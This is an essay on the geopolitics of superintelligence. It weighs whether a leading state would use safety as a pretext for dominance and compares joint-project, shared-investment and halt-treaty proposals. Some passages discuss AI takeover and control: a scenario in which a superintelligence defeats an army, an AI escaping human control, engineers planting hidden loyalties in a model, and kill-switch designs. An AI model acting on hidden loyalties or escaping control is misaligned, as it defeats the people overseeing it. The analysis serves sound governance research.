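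These examples are evidence against the idea that the first state could remake the world as it wished. They are weaker evidence against the pretext thesis, which does not require conquest. A state would already have a great deal of power over other countries if all it could do was stop them from building advanced AI and set the terms on which they used its own.

### Whether a state would use that power

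Offensive realism, a theory of international relations associated with John Mearsheimer, gives a reason to expect that the first state with superintelligence would use safety as a cover for dominance. In this theory, no authority stands above states to protect them, and no state can be sure of another's present or future intentions. The safest course for a great power is therefore to become so strong that nobody can threaten it. Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* applies the theory to artificial intelligence and global hegemony. Rendall and colleagues cite Tinnirello for the point that superintelligence could take the world "from anarchy to hierarchy", with one state at the top.

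On this theory, the first state with superintelligence would use its advantage to stop others from catching up, because even a friendly rival could become dangerous once it had superintelligence too. Fear would be enough to explain this, even if the state had no desire for conquest. Its officials could honestly say that they were acting for safety, if they meant their own country's safety.

Slenzok's *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* criticises the theory for treating a state as a single actor and ignoring its internal politics. A president has to deal with courts, a legislature, generals and voters, any of whom may object to a policy of domination. The United States did not conquer the Soviet Union during its brief nuclear monopoly. Fearon doubts that many leaders would think a first strike worth the risk, even if AI improved its chances.

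But restraints of this kind depend on leaders needing other people. The political theorist Daniel Deudney has written about how societies prevent anyone from becoming too strong to restrain. Inoguchi (2008) praised his book *Bounding Power* for helping to revive classical political theory in thinking about world politics. Thinkers in the republican tradition on which Deudney draws fear both a world with no government and a government that nobody can check. Their remedy is to divide power so that each holder can restrain the others. *The Enlightened Absolutists* recounts that Polybius thought the Roman constitution was stable because the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could check one another, and not simply because Romans were virtuous.

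Superintelligence could upset such a balance. Deudney and Devanshu Singh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, write that it would have the powers people have "traditionally ascribed to gods and God". *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a scenario in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the project's head decides to seize power. The superintelligence defeats the army if the president sends it to capture the data centres, and DARPA can refuse if Congress demands control of the system. The essay concludes that a democracy that built superintelligence would probably become a dictatorship.

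That conclusion depends on one person controlling the system, nobody else having a comparable one, and the AI obeying an illegal order. Developers could address the last condition. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that people should work out in advance what an AI should do if the president orders something that might violate the constitution. An AI that refused would itself be a check on the president.

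The more power a lead brings, the less domestic institutions may be able to restrain its use. A government with moderate power will still need soldiers, officials and companies, who can refuse to help, but their refusal may not matter if its power is overwhelming. Fearon makes this point about the most extreme forecasts, writing that if AI really offered godlike powers, "no accountability mechanisms could be secure enough to trust even one's own government".

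Domestic institutions would also do little to protect foreigners. If a president broke up other countries' AI projects, courts might not object and voters might approve. The current US government already talks about dominance. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes the administration as "laying the groundwork for American AI dominance", and compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which let some countries pull far ahead of the rest. The document is about investment, deregulation and technology exports, so it is evidence of economic rivalry, but much weaker evidence about whether the same government would coerce other countries if it could.

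### Why the winner would abandon the bargain

A state that doubts its own future restraint might try to promise restraint in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an agreement between the United States and China in which the winner of the race would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a sure 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them, because the average share is the same and there is no risk of ending up with nothing.

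An example with made-up numbers shows why the agreement breaks down. Suppose a share *s* of the world's power is worth √*s* to the state that holds it, so the first fifth is worth much more than the last fifth. State A has an 80% chance of winning the race and State B has a 20% chance. They consider a deal that gives A 80% of the power and B 20%, whoever wins.

- If they race, the expected value is 0.8 × √1 = 0.80 for A and 0.2 × √1 = 0.20 for B.
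- If they keep the deal, the value is √0.8 ≈ 0.89 for A and √0.2 ≈ 0.45 for B.

Both are better off with the deal. If A then wins, it gets 0.89 by keeping its promise and 1 by breaking it, and B can no longer do anything about it. If B wins instead, it has a stronger temptation to break its promise, because it gets only 0.45 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it.

B can work this out beforehand. If the deal requires it to drop out of the race, B gives up a chance worth 0.20 for a promise worth 0.45 if A keeps it and nothing otherwise. B should accept only if it thinks A is at least 45% likely to keep its word, and the agreement itself gives B no reason to think so.

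The range of possible deals also shrinks as it becomes clearer who will win. Under the same assumptions, the largest share that A would offer in exchange for certainty is as follows.

| A's chance of winning | Largest share A would give B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 95% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% |

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that such agreements are possible only while nobody knows for sure who will hold power. This conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States offers its deal once it is clearly going to win. By then it would have little reason to offer much, except to keep a desperate rival from attacking. A government that made a generous offer anyway would be asking others to rely on its goodwill and that of every later government.

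The commitment problem would be easier to solve if the winner could not act alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries before superintelligence arrives. Partners that controlled something the winner needed could withhold it if the winner broke its word. This would help Japan or the Netherlands more than China, which would have nothing similar to withhold.

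Two governments could also hand enforcement of a treaty to an AI system that neither could later overrule. Both would have to trust the system and hand over power while each still had some to give.

Members of a winning coalition might also hold back out of fear for themselves. Forethought's essay gives the example of 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 band together and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who sees this coming may prefer a rule against leaving anyone behind. Davidson doubts the fear would be enough. A shared ideology could reassure members that nobody would break away, and the fear would not apply within a single country, because its government could stop a breakaway group.

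### What outsiders can learn from the leader's acts

The first state with superintelligence might announce that no one else may build it because it is too dangerous. Its leader would say this whether they feared a catastrophe or wanted a monopoly, and may not know which motive is driving them. In Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), nations in the race see themselves as "necessary guardians" who must keep hostile powers from getting ahead. Even if a government sincerely believes the world is safe only in its hands, and so is not using safety as a pretext, other countries would still have to live under its control.

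Since the announcement reveals so little, a rival has to judge the leader by its actions. The rival can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, to work out how much each action should change its view of the leader. It compares how likely a sincere leader would be to take that action with how likely a self-serving one would be.

Suppose a rival initially sees a 50% chance that the leader is sincere, as if the leader were drawn at random from 100 sincere leaders and 100 self-serving ones. Suppose also that 90 of the sincere leaders would impose export controls because they fear what the rival would build, and 95 of the self-serving leaders would do so to stay ahead. If the rival sees export controls, the leader is one of these 185, of whom 90 are sincere. The rival would then see about a 49% chance that the leader is sincere, down only slightly from 50%.

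Now suppose the leader opens its own laboratories to the rival's inspectors. Perhaps 50 of the sincere leaders would do this and only 5 of the self-serving ones. Of those 55 leaders, 50 are sincere, so the rival's belief that it faces a sincere leader rises to about 91%.

| What the leader does | Likely if sincere | Likely if self-serving | Rival's belief in sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
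| Imposes export controls | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| Opens its laboratories to inspection | 50% | 5% | 91% |
| Refuses inspection | 50% | 95% | 34% |

On these numbers, Washington's export controls would not give Beijing proof of either bad faith or concern for the world. Refusing inspection would be somewhat better evidence of bad faith, but far from conclusive, because a leading state that sincerely cared about safety might also refuse for fear that inspectors would steal its secrets.

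The result also depends heavily on two assumptions, the rival's initial trust in the leader and how often a self-serving leader would allow inspection. A rival that began only 10% sure of the leader's sincerity would be about 53% sure after the laboratories opened, which may not be enough for it to risk its security. Inspection is convincing only if a self-serving leader would rarely allow it. If such a leader could show visitors a harmless building and hide its most dangerous work elsewhere, it might agree to inspection 40% of the time, and a rival that began 50% sure would end only about 56% sure.

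Even a belief of 91% would be about the people now in charge, and not about their successors.

### Four tests for a pretext

The idea of a costly signal suggests four questions to ask about any supposed safety measure.

1. Does the state accept the same limits? If a government considers some kind of AI too dangerous to build, it should stop its own companies from building it. A ban that applies only to other countries is equally consistent with a desire for monopoly.
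2. Does the measure fit the stated danger? If the worry is that AI will help people make biological weapons, the rules should cover every model that can do so, including an ally's. Restrictions on a rival's factory software would need some other explanation.
3. Does the state offer outsiders checks or benefits? It could let them inspect its work, give them a say in how it uses AI, or share the resulting medicines and energy. A state seeking dominance would be reluctant to give away anything it could not take back.
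4. Does the measure survive when it stops serving advantage? A state that cares about safety should keep a rule that starts to hurt its own industry, as long as the danger remains. If it trades the rule away for better terms on soybeans, safety was probably not the main reason for it.

None of these tests is decisive on its own. Identical limits can favour whoever is ahead, since a freeze on AI progress would leave the leader in front. A sincere leader might also refuse identical limits if it expected its rival to cheat.

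Judging whether a measure fits the danger is easier when states have agreed on standards in advance. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the Perry World House volume, distinguishes a threat to enforce such standards from a pre-emptive strike. The threat refers to a breach of well-defined rules, while a strike becomes more likely when no such rules exist. He also suggests that access to advanced chips could depend on an audit showing that safety standards have been met. A rival could then get the chips by behaving safely. An unconditional ban would deny it the chips however safely it behaved, and so would look more like an attempt to hold it back.

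Accepting checks is also better evidence of a leader's intentions than sharing benefits. Cheap medicine might be worth a great deal to the countries that receive it and cost a rich leader almost nothing. It could also make those countries dependent on the leader. A leader that gave another country's inspectors the right to examine its systems, or let another government veto the systems' military use, would give up some of its freedom to act.

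The best evidence is whether a measure outlasts its usefulness, but that evidence appears only once safety and advantage call for different actions, which might happen late. If a government shows its real priorities only after winning a decisive strategic advantage, other countries will learn them too late to respond. They therefore have reason to look for earlier and smaller cases, in which a safety rule cost the leader money or delayed its progress by a few months.

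A measure that fails one test may still come from mixed motives. A stronger sign of pretext is that every exception, loophole and extension favours the state that wrote the rule.

### Why a self-interested leader might still be bearable

The pretext thesis applies to any state that wins the race. Offensive realism covers China as well as the United States, and a Chinese government would face an equally hard commitment problem. The thesis is a reason to distrust the winner, but it does not by itself show that a different winner would be better. An American who accepted it could still want the United States to win, on the grounds that some state will and that others would be worse.

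The winner might also gain little from treating others badly. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if advanced AI makes the world enormously richer, a state could do better by accepting a smaller share of that wealth than it should expect to do by fighting for all of it. They mean this as a reason to cooperate before anyone has won, but it is also some reason for the winner to share afterwards. In the worked example, State A gave up only about a tenth of the value of total control by keeping its promise. If its citizens already had nearly everything they wanted, they might hardly notice the loss.

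This argument is more persuasive about wealth than about power. A rich leading state could give other countries free energy and medical care. But letting them build their own superintelligence would put its security at risk however rich it was, so offensive realists expect it to refuse. Other countries might then be rich but have no say in the most important decisions.

Self-interest could also prevent the worst disasters. A system that escaped human control, or a pandemic that terrorists designed with AI, would kill the leading state's own people along with everyone else. Fearon notes that the United States and the Soviet Union came to share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and thinks the leading AI powers might agree to contain AI that can design chemical and biological weapons. He expects such an agreement to be harder to police, because the same research has enormous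 legitimate uses.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formal model of competition between superpowers. In the model, a purely self-interested state may prefer a moratorium to a race when the expected harm from losing control of superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy. But the state has to recognise the danger, and governments that badly want to win have a motive to underestimate it.

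For people who fear human extinction above all, this is probably the best answer to the pretext thesis. A selfish monopoly that kept AI under control would be better than several well-meaning states that did not. But this answer covers only the dangers that the leader shares with everyone else. A self-interested state would have strong reasons to stop other countries from building dangerous AI, and much weaker reasons to limit what it did to them with its own.

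## The case for shared control through a joint project

Advocates of a joint project want to remove the need to trust whichever state builds superintelligence first. If several states build it together, and none can run it without the others, no state has to rely on another's promises. Similarly, a bank that puts two locks on its vault and gives the keys to two different managers does not need to know which of them is honest.

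Shared control is only as good as the safeguards that enforce it. The members have to decide who gets access, who can outvote whom, where the computers will be and who will hold the model's weights, the numerical files needed to run it. Each decision depends on whom they trust. Putting all the computers in Texas would require the other members to trust the US government not to seize them, while spreading them across nine countries would require the members to trust nine governments to keep spies out.

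### "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill worked through these choices in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. He models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The project would develop AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, and then superintelligence. He calls his support tentative and expects many of his details to be wrong.

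MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a while, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. He also wants to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. He thinks few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, but a country that builds AGI alone is relying on its leader not being one of them. In a coalition, the other members would insist on checks because each would fear being at the mercy of the rest.

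The project would have nine founders. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry and could withhold them. Taiwan, which makes chips that nobody else can yet replace and so has perhaps the most leverage over Washington, would have no founder's rights. MacAskill leaves it out to improve the chance that China will join. He assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder, so he would let it join as an ordinary member. He admits that the group is unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as possibly the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything.

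The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries "in good standing", which do not attack members or train frontier models without permission, would share 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population. Other countries and large companies could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries would vote.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These include which company builds the system, what values it should have, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights. Four of the nine founders could block such a decision, but they could not force one through, because the United States would have a veto. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that this influence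 over a few decisions would give allies most of the benefits of an international project, and that Washington is more likely to agree if it runs the project day to day.

Most other countries would have almost no say. If every country were in good standing, Brazil's free share would be about 0.16%. Even India's, at about 0.9%, would be too small for a seat on the board, which requires a stake of more than 1%.

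The draft also has two gaps that matter for trust. Companies can own shares but cannot vote with them. If companies bought the whole 23% and those votes dropped out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, enough for a two-thirds majority by itself. Only the founders' consent would then restrain it, and the treaty text leaves that requirement out. The text also lists enforcement as a major decision, so the United States could veto the response if it broke the rules.

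Members would agree not to use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train any model outside the project unless the project approved and could check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. The project could move the threshold as technology changed. Countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a commitment that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

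The trust problem therefore returns for outsiders. Without a key of its own, a country like Brazil or Indonesia would have to rely on a promise and hope that the founders would use their keys on its behalf.

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part of them, so that nobody could decrypt the whole unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought's stated reason is that the United States might otherwise take over the data centres once they had produced AGI.

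These physical locks matter more than the votes, because losing a vote would not stop a government that already had a working superintelligence. They are also the least developed part of the plan. A data centre needs the weights in usable form to run the model, so the chips would have to protect them even from the government whose soldiers guard the building. A kill switch would not stop a secret copy running elsewhere on computers without one. Most of the other founders rely on the United States for their defence, so their leaders might hesitate to shut down its most valuable machines even when they had the right to.

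### Why the United States might agree

The United States is ahead, so it would give up some freedom to act, but MacAskill argues that it would gain a lot in return. Partners would share the cost, which could reach a trillion dollars for a single training run by the end of the decade. They would contribute researchers, some of whom might not want to help one country dominate the world. They would also give the project priority access to advanced chips, and might agree to sell the best ones only to the project.

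Allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, to sell them to China instead, to close their markets to American AI or to build a rival together, as Europe did with Airbus. MacAskill accepts that such threats sound far-fetched today, but he expects governments to behave differently if they come to believe that AGI is close and that they could lose everything by being left out. He also thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would still control most decisions in a joint project.

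The concessions are small enough for Washington to accept because they leave it in charge, but the more control it keeps, the more everyone else still has to trust it. MacAskill says the plan would appeal to the United States because it would let the country "entrench its dominance in AI".

### What happened with the first Intelsat

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe Intelsat's origins in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In the early 1960s the United States had the technology and money to build a satellite network alone. It chose to share one because it was losing the space race and wanted influence in the developing world, where it hoped to stop the spread of communism. If it had left the work to AT&T, the company would probably have built a monopoly that served mainly rich countries.

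Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to develop the system with other nations. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Votes depended on expected use of the network, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. Counting long-distance calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico helped give the United States 60.1% of the votes. Its share would fall as new countries joined, but never below 50.5%.

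The allies had limited power to block decisions. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. For decisions on budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans alone could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

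The other members got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical data. Their companies could win contracts if their price and quality were competitive. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that they lacked the technology. Instead, they negotiated as a bloc and got a promise to renegotiate later. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, the American share could not exceed 40%, and COMSAT lost its role as manager.

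The United States did once share a strategic technology and later give up its majority. But MacAskill and Hadshar report that everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States gave up influence it thought it would lose anyway, in return for control over the early decisions. A lead in AGI might grow instead, and they accept that the United States might then be less willing to make the trade. The draft treaty for AGI postpones the permanent terms until 2045 or five years after AGI arrives, whichever comes first. If AGI came soon, the allies would be negotiating those terms when the United States needed them least, unless the kill switches and the divided weights still worked.

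The Soviet Union's absence did little harm to Intelsat. American negotiators kept the talks away from the United Nations, partly because they feared that Moscow would delay them. The Soviet Union had little need for an international network, since most of its long-distance calls were domestic, and Intersputnik, the system it launched in 1971, stayed small. Satellites also posed no threat of the kind that superintelligence might, and Intelsat's members later built their own regional systems without leaving anyone worse off. But a second superintelligence project would undo the monopoly that is supposed to let the first project slow down, and Chinese developers are already only months behind.

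The history is more encouraging about motives, because the United States shared the network out of self-interest and developing countries still got satellite links. But that interest faded after the Cold War, when the United States had much less reason to win people over with satellites. Competition was also driving prices down, and rich countries stopped supporting the organisation, which became a private company in 2001. Self-interest kept the United States committed while it had a rival, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage would not have one.

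In one respect, the case for a joint project is stronger for AGI than it was for satellites. The United States could launch satellites without its allies' technology, but it needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make advanced chips. This gives the allies bargaining power as long as the United States cannot make the chips itself and does not already have enough of them.

### Other ways to share control

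A "CERN for AGI", named after the European physics organisation that runs the Large Hadron Collider, would be a laboratory that governments fund and run together, either among Western allies or with the whole world. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom thinks that such a laboratory could be fairer than a national project and more acceptable to other great powers, but he expects it to be slow to set up and to struggle to keep pace with companies. Stopping competing projects would require a separate agreement. The laboratory's staff would also have secrets worth stealing, unlike physicists at CERN, who have little to hide from one another.

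Bostrom prefers to build on what already exists. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares worldwide, including to rival governments. A single country might be allowed to own up to 20%. Some shares could carry many more votes than others, and the company could reserve those for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The host government would set the safety rules.

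Bostrom argues that this would be more inclusive than an American government project, which would leave out the 95.8% of people who are not American. On a standard measure of inequality, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything, worldwide share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. An American project would score about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. He also hopes that rich and powerful people in many countries would defend the company against seizure because they had invested in it.

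The host government could take over the company or forbid it to sell its best AI abroad. To guard against this, Bostrom suggests pledges, treaties and data centres in several countries. He also describes a more careful kill switch than MacAskill's. Each country in a group would hold a secret digital key and regularly use it to send a signed message to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the machines.

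Without such devices, a foreign shareholder would depend on American law just when the US government had most reason to change it. Even if the law stayed the same, a Chinese investor might get rich from an American superintelligence and still have no say in how the US military used it. Bostrom does not expect shares to persuade rivals to give up their own projects at present, though he thinks shares might make rivals hurry less.

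China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 and founded it in Shanghai a year later. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement, including Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had ratified the agreement, according to a foreign ministry briefing reported in Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026).

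China formally has less power in WAICO than the United States would have in MacAskill's project. The legal scholar Magliveras (2026) explains that WAICO's council can meet only if two-thirds of the members are present, and that it decides by consensus. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough. With 38 members, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 of them could outvote China.

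But China risks little by accepting this. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's aims as expanding cooperation, widening access to AI and promoting its safe and ethical use. WAICO has a council and a secretariat, but no shared model or data centres. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. These commitments would cost Beijing little, so WAICO is weak evidence about how China would behave with superintelligence.

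| Arrangement | Who decides | Who is left out | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States on most questions; it and its fellow founders on major ones | China as a founder; most poor countries in practice | That the founders would use their keys against the United States |
| CERN-style laboratory | The governments that fund it | Depends on whether membership is Western or worldwide | That staff from rival states will not steal the model |
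| Open global investment | Company boards, shareholders and the host government | People and countries without money to invest | That the host will respect foreign owners |
| WAICO | Member states, by consensus or a two-thirds vote | The United States, which has not joined | That China will apply the same principles to its own most advanced AI |

### How the project would look from Beijing

To the Chinese government, MacAskill's project might look like the democratic lead under another name. The only founders would be the United States and its partners. They would have the best chips, build superintelligence first and cut off any country that refused their terms. The Soviet government similarly feared an American-dominated body in 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy.

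The voting shares support the suspicion. Even if China joined, bought all of the 23% on offer and won over every country in good standing, together they would have only 33% of the votes. The United States and its fellow founders would have 67%, just over the two-thirds that a major decision requires, so China could not block anything the founders agreed on.

A defender of the project could answer that it would still restrain the United States in ways a national lead would not. American companies would also have to stop training frontier models outside the project, so the ban would apply to the country that wrote it. The draft treaty calls for rules to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person, and several governments could check for such loyalty. China would get a share of the profits. The realistic alternative may be an American monopoly without these restraints or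 any profit-sharing.

These are real improvements, and some would require concessions from Washington. But they might not reassure Beijing unless it could imagine Japan, Britain or Germany stopping an American attack on Chinese interests. If it saw the founders as one bloc, the extra keys would do little to reassure it. The offer would be more convincing if China had its own key.

### Secrets and theft

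Including China properly would make a joint project much more reassuring but much harder to run. A member that could study the model might copy it, leave and build a more powerful version in secret. Even a project among allies would risk theft, because one spy would be enough to steal the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND Corporation study which found that companies may be unable to protect their models' weights from determined states without government help. Bostrom doubts that a laboratory could stop theft if its staff came from all over the world and perhaps had diplomatic protection.

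Partial access could help. Forethought suggests that a few founders could have full access to the technology while later members had less. A country also does not need to see a model to stop it. With Bostrom's keys, China could help shut down the data centres without learning anything about the AI inside them.

That would let China stop the system without knowing how to build it, and is probably the best reply to the problem of theft. But China still couldn't direct the system. It would also need to know that every important data centre was connected to the switch, and that the United States was not running another project elsewhere. It would therefore still need verification, through site inspections or some other means.

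The United States would be taking a risk too. If a set number of members could halt the project, a hostile group of that size could do so at a critical moment, perhaps while its own secret programme caught up. Requiring more members to agree to a halt would make this harder, but it would also make it harder to stop the United States from seizing the project.

### A monopoly with no one outside it

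A joint project that worked would be the only place where anyone could build superintelligence, so whoever captured it would have no competitors. A research note in Forethought's series argues that the first AGI project could turn into a world government without anyone planning it. One of MacAskill's main doubts about his own plan is that it could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. If several companies have comparable systems, each can help expose or resist misuse of another's.

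The threat could come from inside the project as well as from a member state. The project would hire a company to build the AI, and its engineers would understand the system better than any government delegate. An official or engineer who gave the AI a hidden loyalty could control it regardless of how the member states voted. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about an American government project, recommends a board of technical experts with binding authority, protected ways for staff to object, and plans for responding to an internal power grab. A joint project would need all of these, and it would have an advantage because the people doing the checking would answer to different governments.

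If the project's monopoly were narrower, anyone who captured it would gain less power. Another Forethought note proposes that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially automated AI research, and leave companies free to develop others. Rivals would then keep some strength of their own. This depends on separating dangerous abilities from useful ones, and the author is uncertain whether that is technically possible.

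People whose greatest fear is losing control of AI have reason to accept a single joint project, just as they have reason to accept a selfish monopoly. Those who are more afraid of tyranny have reason to want several projects, even if competition speeds them up. MacAskill's plan depends on nine governments being enough to prevent tyranny and few enough to make decisions. The first condition is the more doubtful, since one of the nine would have most of the votes and half of the computers.

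### What governments and companies offered in 2026

OpenAI called for an international body to govern AI several times in 2026. In May its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, backed one that the United States would lead and China could join. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Lehane compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency and suggested linking governments' existing AI safety institutes. In June, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that such an organisation should make it possible to slow frontier AI development when necessary. Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

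In July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more specific proposal for a US-led forum that would set standards, assess risks and give AI access to the countries and companies that followed the rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). In September he took the call for global standards to the UN Security Council (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI had published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which includes a section headed "The United States should lead". By the end of November, the company was proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*.

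OpenAI has an interest in how such a body works. If access to AI became the reward for good behaviour, an American company would be selling that reward. Common standards would bind OpenAI's competitors, but they would also bind OpenAI, which would give up some freedom if the body had the power to order a slowdown. Under all of these proposals, companies would follow shared rules but keep building and owning their own systems, so OpenAI would not have to hand its models to a group of governments.

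The US government has shown less interest. White House officials indicated before May that they would reject worldwide governance of AI, although before Trump's visit to Beijing that month officials said they would explore a regular channel for discussing AI with China. The Chinese government has been much more favourable to international organisations. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, presents WAICO as a body for all humanity. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said at WAICO's launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

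Each government's position fits its interests. The leader has little reason to share control, and the country that is behind gains from rules that everyone helps to write. Neither has offered to put its most advanced models, or the data centres that train them, under anyone else's control.

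## The case for limits on every state, and whether checking can replace trust

A joint project would still build superintelligence. Some researchers think nobody should build it until people know how to keep it under control. If every state stopped short of building it, nobody would have to guess how the first state to have it would behave. But each state would need to be confident that the others had stopped.

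Supporters of a halt hope that verification can provide most of that confidence. Others would rely on threats, so that any state racing ahead would expect its rivals to wreck its project. Both approaches are meant to work without goodwill, but they require states to be able to see what their rivals are doing.

### An agreement to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, has warned for years that superintelligence would probably escape human control and kill everyone. In November 2025 its researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) published a draft treaty to prevent this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They hope it will also appeal to less pessimistic people. They argue that many experts see around a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and that governments accept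 far less risk from nuclear power.

A pause by one country would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody else did, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition and bring in almost every other country through persuasion, offers of security and computing power for permitted uses, or, if necessary, sanctions.

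An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members and could add others later. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can update the rules quickly as the technology changes.

The treaty would limit both computing power and research, because AI improves through both. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is strict enough that it would have prohibited the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. MacAskill's joint project would set a limit for outside developers a thousand times higher than the treaty's. People could keep using today's models.

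To enforce the limit, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory and monitor how people use them. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia chip) would have to keep them in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and small companies as well as large companies.

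The research ban would cover work that makes general AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify, but not narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is "normally a bad idea", but see no alternative. By the estimate they use, better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, would produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁴ does today.

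The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They would also want broad agreement that the methods will work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project to build it. Somebody would have to decide when these conditions had been met, and both governments on the council would have a stake in the decision. The government that expected to win a restarted race would have a motive to declare the problem solved, and its rival to keep raising new doubts.

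### What the leader would give up, and what others would have to accept

The treaty does well on the first test for a pretext, because the United States would accept the same limits as everyone else. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Some of that lead would survive in the short run, however, because American companies could keep using models that China would no longer be allowed to surpass. Beijing might accept a gap of a few months more readily than one of several years, which gives it a reason to prefer an early agreement.

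Other countries, such as Brazil and Indonesia, would have less reason to be satisfied, because they would live under limits that Washington and Beijing could change without their agreement. The pretext thesis could then apply to a pair of states, which might hold everyone else back in the name of safety. A larger council would reduce this danger but make the rules slower to change.

The treaty could also strengthen authoritarian governments, since it would give them a reason to monitor computers and keep track of scientists. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling superintelligence. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and controllable. Someone who thinks it is far away would see much less reason to accept the surveillance.

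A shorter pause might also be enough if AI systems could do the research needed to make their successors safe. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because early systems might not be capable enough to solve the problem and more capable ones might not be safe enough to trust with it. Amodei, who opposes a halt, is more optimistic.

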